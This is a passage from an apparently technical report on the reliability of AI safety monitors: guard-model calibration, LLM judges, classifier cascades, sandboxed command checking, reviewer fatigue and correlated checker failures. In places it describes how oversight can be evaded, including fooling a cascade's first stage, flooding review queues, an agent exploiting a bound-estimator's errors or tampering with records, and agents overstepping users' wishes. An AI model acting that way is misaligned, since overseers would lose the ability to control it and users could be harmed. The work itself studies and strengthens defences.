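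On one task, three judges were highly confident but did little better than guessing. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 had to say whether a chatbot's answer contained made-up claims, with no reference text to compare it with. On 200 answers, half of them faulty, they agreed with the human labels 54–56% of the time, while their average confidence was 91–96%. JEV's confident verdicts were no more reliable than its doubtful ones (AUROC 0.498), so no confidence threshold could have picked out its errors. A safety component that has to judge an agent's claims without the records behind them might have the same problem.

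A stronger judge is not always safer in this respect. These are the results for single verdicts with a confidence of at least 90%, on RewardBench, a set of ordinary comparisons, and JudgeBench, a harder set:

| | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| JEV's confident verdicts that were wrong | 2.1% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6's confident verdicts that were wrong | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Share of JEV's errors that were confident | 21% | 12% |
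| Share of GPT-6's errors that were confident | 41% | 25% |
| Share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors that were confident | 53% | 68% |

A check with a 90% confidence threshold would have missed about two thirds of Gemini's errors on JudgeBench. These figures are only a rough guide to safety components, because Li, Miao and colleagues tested judges on finished answers, not on agents' actions.

### When the probabilities are too extreme

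One cause of confident errors is poor calibration. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured it for nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. They used the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups verdicts into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over all $N$ verdicts:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

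Suppose a guard gives 800 verdicts with an average confidence of 98%, of which 90% are right, and 200 with an average confidence of 70%, of which 65% are right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4 percentage points.

The best averages in the study were 14.4 points for judging prompts and 11.4 for judging responses. On one set of prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence above 90%.

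Newer guards are not consistently better. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 12 existing guards with their own LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and compares how well it can restore them on the assumption that the text is safe and on the assumption that it is unsafe. These are the averages for five of the models:

| Guard | ECE (points) | Log loss |
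|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8 | 0.48 |

The 2024 study also tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and their averages there were between 14 and 24 points. Their figures are lower here probably because the benchmarks are different. Of the newer guards in the table, only LLaDA-Guard has a lower ECE than these two.

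Log loss penalizes confident errors much more than ECE does. An error made with 90% confidence adds 2.3 to the total before averaging, and one made with 99.99% confidence adds 9.2. Llama Guard 4 has a slightly better ECE than Qwen3Guard but more than three times its log loss, so it probably makes some errors with extreme confidence. A supervisor that compared only the ECEs would wrongly choose Llama Guard 4.

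A high ECE can have causes other than overconfidence. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, and its ECE on OpenAI's moderation set was 26.9 points. Much of that gap probably arises because strict mode follows a different policy from the people who labelled the set.

Liu and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9 points and an F1 score of 92.8 for WildGuard on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. An F1 that high means at most 13% of the verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate, so if both figures are right, most of the ECE comes from WildGuard being less confident than it should have been.

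The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores behind the probabilities by a constant. With a constant of 2, a confidence of 98% becomes 88%. Liu and colleagues chose the constant using one benchmark and applied it to the others. Llama Guard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 28.5 to 26.3 points, and the ECE of MD-Judge, the best guard for responses, rose from 11.4 to 14.5. Li, Miao and colleagues found that scaling improved JEV's log loss on one task and worsened it on two.

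When there are only two labels, temperature scaling also can't change how verdicts rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same and a wrong verdict that ranked above most correct ones still does.

### When a new case looks like an old one

A component can be calibrated on cases like its training data and still be confidently wrong on others. Llama Guard's expected calibration error was 9.0 points on OpenAI's moderation set and 68.1 on a set of harmful requests from HarmBench. Confidence in a two-way verdict is at least 50%, so underconfidence alone can't produce a gap of more than 50 points between confidence and accuracy. Llama Guard must therefore have confidently cleared many of the harmful requests.

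Guards make mistakes partly because they react to words that usually indicate danger. WildGuard was right on only 77% of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito". In another test, Lek and colleagues paired the same safe response with a safe prompt and with an unsafe one, and asked the guards to judge only the response. Qwen3Guard flagged the response as unsafe 42 percentage points more often after the unsafe prompt. These mistakes are false alarms, but a guard that relies on such words could also miss a dangerous action described in ordinary language. Several guards also did much worse when the decisive words came early in a long prompt, followed by harmless filler.

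*UniGuard* (2026) describes a way to train against this. The developers show the guard the same case in several formats. For each format, they compare the guard's confidence with the average probability it gives to the correct label in the other formats. The guard gets a large penalty if its confidence is higher than that average and a small one if it is lower. They penalize overconfidence more because escalation can deal with too much doubt but not with too much confidence. The method should help with formats similar to those in training, but it relies on the labels being correct.

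### When the labels were wrong

If the people who labelled the training data marked a dangerous kind of action as safe, a component that learns well will confidently do the same. None of its signals will look unusual, because the case is familiar and the verdict fits the data. A calibration test labelled by the same people would count the verdict as correct. *UniGuard*'s method would then train the guard to be confidently wrong in every format.

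The experiments above don't measure how often training labels cause confident errors, but Li, Miao and colleagues found many wrong labels in a test set. They took 240 answers from HaluEval, a benchmark about made-up claims. Without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts, one of them re-examined every answer that JEV or GPT-6 had judged differently from the label. Both judges had contradicted the label on 26 answers, and in 24 of these the evidence did not support the label. With corrected labels, JEV's errors on the 240 answers fell from 30 to 10 and GPT-6's from 32 to 4.

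Bad labels can make a measured rate of confident errors much too high. The rate can also be too low, because apart from a few controls, nobody rechecked the answers on which both judges agreed with the label.

### Other estimates of uncertainty

The same component can look sure or unsure depending on how the supervisor estimates its uncertainty. There are five common methods:

| Signal | How to compute it | When it fails |
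|---|---|---|
| Label probability | Convert the model's raw scores for "safe" and "unsafe" into probabilities that add up to 100% | The scores are extreme for right and wrong verdicts alike |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a probability | The model gives high numbers out of habit |
| Repeated sampling | Run the case several times and count how often the verdict changes | The model makes the same mistake every time |
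| Ensemble disagreement | Run several models and count how many disagree | The models share the mistake |
| Distance from training data | Represent each case as a list of numbers and measure how far it is from the nearest training cases | Safe and unsafe cases lie close together, or the nearby labels are wrong |

Reasoning before giving a label can make a guard's label probability useless as a measure of uncertainty. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one, presumably because the reasoning had already settled the verdict. When false alarms were limited to 1%, that guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. A guard that gave only a label had an expected calibration error of 4.3 points. Letting a component reason may therefore leave the enforcement layer without usable intermediate scores to show when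 the component is unsure.

The reliability of stated confidence depends heavily on the model. GPT-6's stated probabilities detected its errors on JudgeBench with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.75 for JEV's label probabilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro also stated its probabilities, but most of its errors on the same benchmark were confident.

JEV gave the same verdict in all 96 repeated requests. Rewording the instructions changed 4 of 48 verdicts. Reversing the order of the two answers changed 95 of 1,850, but only 3 of those had a confidence of 90% or more, so the cascade would have escalated nearly all of them anyway. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, about half of the verdicts that changed had been confident, and averaging the two orders raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91. Varying the presentation is therefore most useful for a component whose confident verdicts are unstable, and it doesn't help with a mistake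 that persists through every rewording.

Ensembles have a similar weakness. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared JEV with three inexpensive language models that scored essays, chatbot replies and other texts. On JEV's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated JEV's answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. If the enforcement layer escalated whenever any of the three disagreed with JEV, it would catch at most about one in eight of these errors. Some of the errors may be differences in how strictly people and models grade, since the models agreed more with each other than with the human raters.

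A much stronger second model may not catch confident errors either. Li, Miao and colleagues found 2,332 cases in which JEV was 100% confident. According to the labels, JEV was wrong on about 50 of them, and GPT-6 was wrong on nearly all of the same ones. Some of these apparent errors are probably bad labels, but checking whether the two models disagreed would have exposed almost none of the real ones.

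Distance from training data is the only one of the five that doesn't use a model's verdicts. It could reveal a tool or subject that the component has never seen, even if the component is confident. But most measures put "stop taking warfarin" and "do not stop taking warfarin" close together. An outside vendor may also refuse to share its training data.

### Keeping many theories at once

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose an oracle that keeps many theories about how the world works. Each theory has a posterior probability, proportional to how plausible it was beforehand times how well it predicted the data. Each also predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. Suppose there are three theories:

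| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 2% | 0.0018 |
| C | 1% | 60% | 0.0060 |

The average prediction is the sum of the products, 0.87%. If the enforcement layer rejects actions with a risk above 1%, it will allow this one. The cautious rule instead picks the theory with the largest product, C, and uses C's prediction of 60% as an upper bound on the risk, so the enforcement layer rejects the action.

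The proof is short. Call the true theory $\tau^*$, the cautious one $\tilde\tau$, the data $D$ and harm $H$. The cautious theory has the largest product, so

$$P(\tau^* \mid D)\,P(H \mid \tau^*) \le P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,P(H \mid \tilde\tau).$$

With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior probability, so $P(\tilde\tau \mid D) \le P(\tau^* \mid D)$. The inequality can then hold only if $P(H \mid \tau^*) \le P(H \mid \tilde\tau)$, so the true risk is no higher than the bound.

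This requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior probability above zero, and the observations to be independent draws from one unchanging source. An agent breaks the second condition when its actions affect what it observes next. The theorem also gives no figure for how much data is enough.

A second version drops that condition. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts. In the example, $\alpha$ = 0.05 keeps A and B and gives a bound of 2%. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.01 also keeps C and raises the bound to 60%. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability, the bound holds at every step with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

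Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulated game with ten actions, where any reward above a limit caused an explosion. The game had 1,024 initially equally likely settings, so a 90% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.0001. At very low values of $\alpha$, the oracle rejected almost every action, which prevented explosions but earned little reward. At high values, explosions were frequent. In between, the results were similar to those from averaging the theories' predictions, and sometimes there were both more explosions and less reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cautious rule balances safety and usefulness better than averaging does.

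The proposal addresses confident errors that come from settling on one theory too early, but it is weaker against bad labels. Suppose one theory predicts real harm and another predicts recorded harm. Both fit the data equally well while the records are accurate, but if the records start to go wrong, the data will favour the second theory. Bengio and colleagues point out that an oracle that keeps both theories could at least block the first attempt to tamper with the records, if tampering is harm under the first theory.

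They list six open problems:

- The bound may be so cautious that the agent can do little.
- Computing the posterior probabilities is difficult for realistic sets of theories.
- The oracle has to find the cautious theory quickly, while the agent waits.
- A complete theory of the world is too large to handle, so the bounds would have to work with partial ones.
- Someone has to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into something with a probability.
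- A neural network that estimates the bound will make errors, and the agent may learn to exploit them.

The last problem matters most here because a network that estimates the bound can be confidently wrong in the same ways as any other safety component.

### Checks that ignore the component's confidence

A random audit is as likely to select a confident error as any other case. If 2.1% of confident verdicts are wrong, as with JEV on RewardBench, a random sample of 300 of them will contain about six errors, enough to show a problem. Random audits are good for testing whether confident verdicts are right as often as they should be, but they seldom find mistakes as rare as the misses in the invented example.

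Targeted tests are better at finding such mistakes. The supervisor takes a case known to be unsafe and changes it without making it safe, for example by rewording it, changing its format or adding harmless filler. If the change preserved the meaning, nobody has to label the new version, and any confident "safe" verdict on it is a miss. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guards' scores shift between paraphrases, especially in smaller models, and that training for consistent scores also improved calibration. However, these tests find only the weaknesses that someone thought to test for, and they don't show how often such cases occur in real traffic.

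The supervisor can also track which classes of cases anyone has audited, as Malomgré and Simoens do with audit coverage uncertainty. It can then hold back the component's confident verdict if the new danger falls into an unaudited class. But if the case looks familiar, the supervisor may assign it to an audited class and accept the verdict, so the tracking can fail on the same cases as the component.

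Coverage would be more informative if it depended on what the audits found. If the supervisor checked 300 randomly chosen cases from a class and found no errors, it could record that at most about 1% of that class is likely to be wrong, instead of only marking the class as audited. It should also restart the count when the component changes. If it found errors, the recorded limit would rise, and the enforcement layer could hold cases from that class for review again.

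## What do further checks cost, and who can carry them out?

Every method of checking for a safety component's mistakes produces cases that somebody has to read. In the invented example, a supervisor that rereads all the allowed calls raises 49,531 flags a month. At five minutes each, these take about 4,130 hours to read, or full-time work for 26 people. The readers would confirm 80 unsafe calls, one for every 52 hours of work.

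If the supervisor rereads only the 20,000 borderline calls, with the same error rates, it raises about 1,060 flags, of which 64 are real problems. One person could read all the flags in 88 hours. Rereading the other 969,110 calls would catch 16 more real problems, at about 250 hours of human work each. That is a lot of work to save a scratch file, but little compared with the damage if the call would have deleted a company's main database.

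### Cheap checks on everything, expensive checks on a few

Machines can share out the work in the same way, in a cascade whose cheap first checker passes only suspicious cases to a more expensive one. If the two cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per case, and the first passes on a fraction $f$ of cases, the average cost per case is

$$c_1 + f\,c_2.$$

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues measured how little computation a first checker needs to detect prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. Anthropic's existing approach used a separate model, and screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic with Claude 3.5 Haiku added about 25% to the computation required. The researchers instead trained probes on the guarded model's activations, and also tried retraining a copy of its last layer as a classifier.

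| Checker | Added compute, as a share of the guarded model's | Accuracy on the test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, averaged over the whole prompt | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe, running average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About the same as a separate classifier costing 25% |

The costs of 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrative, because the true ones depend on details of the model that Anthropic keeps confidential.

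The running average matters because a dangerous passage may be short. Suppose ten tokens (pieces of words) in a 1,000-token prompt score 0.9 and the rest score 0.01. The average over the whole prompt is only 0.02. The running average gives half its weight to the newest token's score and half to the previous average, so it climbs to 0.90 by the end of the passage. The probe reports the highest value the running average reaches.

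With a full-size classifier as the second stage, the best cascades use less than a tenth of the compute of the classifier alone, without a significant loss of accuracy. For example, if the probe uses 0.1% of the guarded model's compute, the classifier uses 100%, and the probe sends 5% of harmless prompts to the classifier, the cascade uses 0.1% + 5% × 100% = 5.1% on harmless prompts. Some cascades were even slightly more accurate than the classifier alone, because the probe cleared harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged. However, the hostile test prompts came from people attacking other classifiers, and nobody had deliberately attacked these probes.

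### What a production cascade costs

Anthropic has since built a cascade for real traffic and paid people to attack it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange, and a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the suspicious ones. The final score for a suspicious exchange is a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's.

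The system ran on production traffic for a month in shadow mode, scoring exchanges without acting on them. The probe sent 5.5% of the traffic to the second model, and the system would have refused 0.05%. In a million exchanges, the second model would check 55,000 and the system would refuse 500. One person could review those 500 refusals in 42 hours, at about five minutes each.

The table compares it with three earlier designs. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

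| Design | Compute, relative to the oldest design | High-risk flaws found | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

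The 3.5% is a share of the old classifiers' compute, not the guarded model's. Anthropic reported an overhead of 23% for its first version. If the oldest design in the table has about the same overhead, the new one adds less than 1% to the guarded model's compute. Cascading accounts for only part of the saving. Compute fell by a factor of 5.4 between the second and third designs, but a newer, better-optimised classifier would have cut it by a factor of three without a cascade.

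The evidence on robustness is weaker. Attackers found one high-risk flaw in the new cascade in 198,000 attempts. At the oldest design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The new cascade may well be the hardest to break, but this result isn't enough to establish that.

### What the first stage clears

In a cascade, cases that the first stage clears never reach the later checkers. In the invented example, these include the 20 misses outside the borderline group. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who can get the weak model to classify a prompt as harmless bypasses the strong one.

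In Claude Code's two-stage classifier, the slower second stage removes most of the false alarms, but Anthropic found that it also raises the miss rate, from 6.6% to 17% on actions that overstepped the user's wishes and from 1.8% to 5.7% on synthetic attempts to leak data. A dangerous action gets through if either stage clears it. Even with a perfect second stage, the 6.6% of overstepping actions that the first stage missed would still have run. The actual second stage also cleared about one in nine of the overstepping actions that the first had caught. These shares are rough because there were only 52 overstepping actions.

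An operator can measure how many cases the first stage wrongly clears by sending a random sample of cleared cases to the second stage. Sampling 1% of the cleared prompts would raise the cost of the cascade above from 5.1% to about 6%. Very rare misses would still seldom appear in the sample.

A cascade can save people far more work than it saves machines. In the Codex snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, all 720 actions that reached Auto-review would have needed a user's approval in the older mode. Auto-review denied seven of them. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overstepping and 99.3% of prompt injections meant to run malicious code or to leak or upload data.

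### Giving the checker more to look at

Having another reader check a command doesn't help if the danger isn't in its text. The same command to clean up and rebuild a project may delete only temporary files in one project but all the source code in another, depending on a file the command refers to. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a checker called Caper for such cases. Caper runs each command in an isolated container with no network connection, records which files the command read or changed and which connections it tried to make, and gives a language model a short report. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the container to its earlier state and tells the agent why the command was rejected.

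Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems. On 682 tasks from a public benchmark, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper and 14.8–21.2% with the others. On 102 tasks where a harmless-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper and 35.3–94.1% with the others. Each of these 102 tasks was paired with one that used the same command but a harmless tool, and Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. Checkers that read only text tended to block both tasks in a pair or neither.

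Wu and colleagues built the second set of tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses, so it exaggerates Caper's advantage on ordinary work. One of the six systems was Claude Code's auto mode with another company's model as the classifier, so its result doesn't measure Anthropic's own classifier. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the container, such as a sent email or a payment. Within those limits, it replaces human reading with machine time and gives the model evidence that a person approving the command would rarely have.

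### A reviewer who gets tired

The cost rule for escalation assumed that a check costs the same and works equally well however many cases came before it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption. The data are 125 actions by a coding agent, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server, which Turan chose to be difficult and labelled alone. Written rules score the clear cases, and Claude Haiku gives the others a risk score from 0 to 100. The guard lets an action run if its score is below a threshold and otherwise escalates it to a person. Turan assigned these costs:

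| Turan's label | Actions | Cost of letting it run | Cost of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| Should never run | 31 | 50 | 1 |

With a perfect reviewer, escalating almost everything cost the least, because the guard couldn't catch every dangerous action without also escalating nearly all the safe ones. Turan counts both the lower rows as dangerous.

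Turan then lets the reviewer tire. After $\ell$ reviews, the chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 cases, catches 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th, and catches only 20% from the 65th onwards.

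| Capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Past the safest rate, each extra escalation does more damage by tiring the reviewer than it prevents by getting an action reviewed.

Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about real people. It also depends on the order of the queue, which Turan doesn't discuss. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, escalating more could never lower safety. It would only add cases at the end of the queue, where even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five and the guard would have caught none. With perfect sorting and a capacity of 25, escalating everything would let through 37% of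 the dangerous actions instead of 57%. So the warning applies mainly to live approvals, where each action needs a verdict as it arrives, and less to audits of past flags, which the auditor can sort first.

Another problem with the labels is that reviewers may disagree about which actions are safe. Turan had a language model label the same actions in the roles of three reviewers. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe while the "cautious" one called only 45. The reviewers were simulated, but the results suggest that some of the "misses" are disagreements about policy.

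An attacker can also exploit reviewers' fatigue by filling the queue with harmless requests. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalates few routine actions resists this attack for longer, but not indefinitely.

### How well people review

Anthropic's paid testers provide some real evidence of fatigue. Anthropic reports that they refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% later. Some of that decline may be selection, since testers who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests. The low refusal rate at the start is more worrying than the decline. Turan's reviewer starts out perfect, but Anthropic's testers approved about five in six dangerous commands at that stage.

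People seem to read more carefully when they are asked to approve something larger. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission. This is weak evidence, because users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but it suggests asking them to approve a few whole plans instead of many single commands.

Sorting a supervisor's flags is much more like the second kind of work. In the invented example, only one flag in 619 is real, so someone who reads twelve an hour confirms an unsafe call about once every six and a half working days. After a few days of only false flags, most people would expect the next one to be false too.

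The opposite mistake is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated verdict without checking it properly. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) list it among the reasons people may miss errors by hospital models, along with the loss of skills they no longer practise. They propose two tiers of review. Language models acting as judges would screen outputs often and cheaply, and people would review the flagged cases. People would also check the judges from time to time ("audit the auditor"). Clinicians would regularly do important tasks without AI so that they could still recognise a bad answer and take over if the hospital had to switch a model off.

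Kellogg and colleagues propose this but don't report a trial of it. The periodic check would have to include cases that the judges cleared, or it would not find any errors they missed. Kellogg and colleagues also suggest getting more from each human review by pooling errors from tasks that rely on the same ability. In their example, a hospital uses one model to summarise hospital stays, write up consultations and draft discharge instructions. Missing information is too rare in each task to stand out, but the pooled cases show that the model drops details when its input is too long.

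*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. If one flag in 50 were a planted unsafe call, each full-time reviewer would see about 38 a month. That is enough to notice a reviewer who catches only half of them, although the estimated catch rate would be uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way. The paper also suggests tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agent. A decline could mean that the agent has improved, but if reviewers are also missing more planted errors, they have probably stopped looking. The paper also recommends dropping targets for output volume, because counting cases per hour gives reviewers a reason not to read each case.

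### When the queue is full

Suppose the supervisor checks calls before they run, and the operator has 20 reviewers instead of 26. The reviewers can read 38,400 flags a month, which leaves another 11,131 unread each month. If they review flagged calls in order, a call flagged after three months will wait nearly four weeks.

Waits become long well before flags arrive faster than reviewers can handle them. Suppose one reviewer handles an average of 12 flags an hour, and arrivals and reading times vary at random as standard queueing models assume. A flag then waits about 5 minutes on average when 6 arrive per hour, and about 55 minutes when 11 do. An operator who staffs for the average month will therefore keep many agents waiting.

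The operator can block the calls that nobody has time to read. About 11,113 of these 11,131 calls are harmless, so blocking them would mostly stop users' legitimate work. At the earlier loss of 10 per wrong block, the total loss would be about 111,000. Users may then bypass the check altogether. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to a mode without restrictions, or allow every command that begins with "python". Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off.

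Letting the flagged calls run and logging them results in a smaller loss on these numbers, since about 18 would be unsafe, for a loss of 18,000. Only 0.16% of flagged calls are unsafe, well below the 0.99% at which blocking becomes the better choice. But the harm may fall on people who had no say, such as customers whose data the agent leaks, and an operator can easily set the value of those people's losses too low. A log helps them only if somebody reads it while the damage can still be undone. This option therefore suits reversible actions, and an operator who uses it for deletions or payments is accepting the harm in advance.

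Slowing the agents down avoids both kinds of mistake but delays their work. In the example, they would have to run at about 78% of their normal speed. If the operator slows all of them, users whose agents raised no flags also wait. A limit on each agent delays those that raise the most flags, and also makes it harder for one attacker to use up the reviewers' time. Slowing agents down is worst for users with urgent work, such as an engineer whose agent is repairing a failed server.

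Deployed systems mix these choices. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a time-out is handled separately from a denial, and the agent receives a message that a time-out alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. When running unattended, it ends the process instead, which is safe for most tasks but could leave a database change half finished.

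According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, Claude Code starts a session in manual mode when the automatic check isn't available. Users then have to check commands themselves, which may be less safe, since Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did.

If routine actions keep needing review, OpenAI advises operators to widen the sandbox slightly so that fewer actions are sent for review. For example, the operator could let the agent write to one more folder or run one particular test command. The permission has to be narrow. A rule that allows everything beginning with "python" would also reduce reviews, but it would let the agent run almost any program without a check.

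## How do errors pass from one layer to the next?

Most of the calculations so far assume that the supervisor's errors are independent of the classifier's. If the two tend to fail on the same calls, the supervisor adds much less safety than its own error rate suggests. Its mistakes can also affect later cases, because developers use its verdicts to correct the classifier.

### When two checkers miss the same calls

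Suppose the classifier misses 10% of unsafe calls and the supervisor misses 20%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of unsafe calls. For miss rates $p$ and $q$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the misses, the joint miss rate is

$$pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent, and positive if the two checkers tend to miss the same calls. Here the square root is 0.12, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08, or 8%. The joint rate can't exceed the classifier's miss rate of 10%. It reaches that limit at a correlation of about 0.67, when the supervisor misses every call that the classifier misses.

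In the invented example, the classifier misses 100 of the 1,000 unsafe calls:

| Correlation | Unsafe calls that both miss | Classifier's misses that the supervisor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 68 |
| 0.3 | 56 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.67 | 100 | 0 |

An ordinary test of the supervisor wouldn't show whether its errors are correlated with the classifier's. With a correlation of 0.5, the supervisor still catches 800 of the 1,000 unsafe calls, but the classifier has already blocked 780 of those. The operator therefore has to test the supervisor on calls the classifier misses. If the operator plants 100 unsafe calls, about ten will get past the classifier. The supervisor should miss about two of those ten if the errors are independent, and about eight if the correlation is 0.5. Ten cases are usually enough to distinguish between these two possibilities, but not between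 correlations of 0.1 and 0.2.

The correlation can also determine whether checks are worth their cost. In the earlier example, checking the 20,000 borderline calls saved about 34,000 because the supervisor stopped 64 of the 80 unsafe ones. If it stopped only 16, the same checks would lose about 14,000.

The joint miss rate is especially sensitive to correlation between checkers when each checker's own miss rate is small. If two checkers each miss 1% of unsafe calls, both miss 0.01% of them when their misses are independent. A correlation of 0.1 raises this to about 0.11%, eleven times as much. An operator who multiplies several small miss rates together can therefore greatly underestimate the joint rate.

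Extra layers also add false alarms. If either layer can block a call, a harmless call must clear both to run. With false-alarm rates of 1% and 5% and independent errors, the two layers together block about 5.95% of harmless calls, or 59,441 a month, compared with 9,990 for the classifier alone. Correlation helps here because the more the layers' false alarms overlap, the fewer harmless calls are blocked in total. But even if the supervisor's false alarms include all of the classifier's, the supervisor adds 39,960 wrong blocks a month, regardless of whether it catches 20 or 80 of the classifier's misses.

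If both layers must agree before they block a call, and their errors are independent, false alarms fall to 0.05% but the miss rate rises to 28%.

### Programs written separately that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program for the same task, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method can be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

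*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a reference program.

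Twenty-three of the versions were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. If the versions had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In fact, two or more failed together on 1,255. A program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all 323. By chance, fewer than one shared failure would have been expected between the two.

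About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer checked whether the angle at one point was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson had tested only one fairly small program. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, but not that it is useless.

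*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents from five systems, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. One very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for about 85 of the 115, which makes the excess look smaller than in 1986. Within each language, there were between 17 and 155 times as many joint failures as expected.

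Many of the agents made the same geometry mistake. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, flat triangle that circle is much bigger than the smallest one that contains them.

Voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. A vote removes a mistake that only one of the three programs makes, but if two make the same mistake, they outvote the correct one.

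### Why independent work doesn't produce independent errors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on input $x$. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

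$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta).$$

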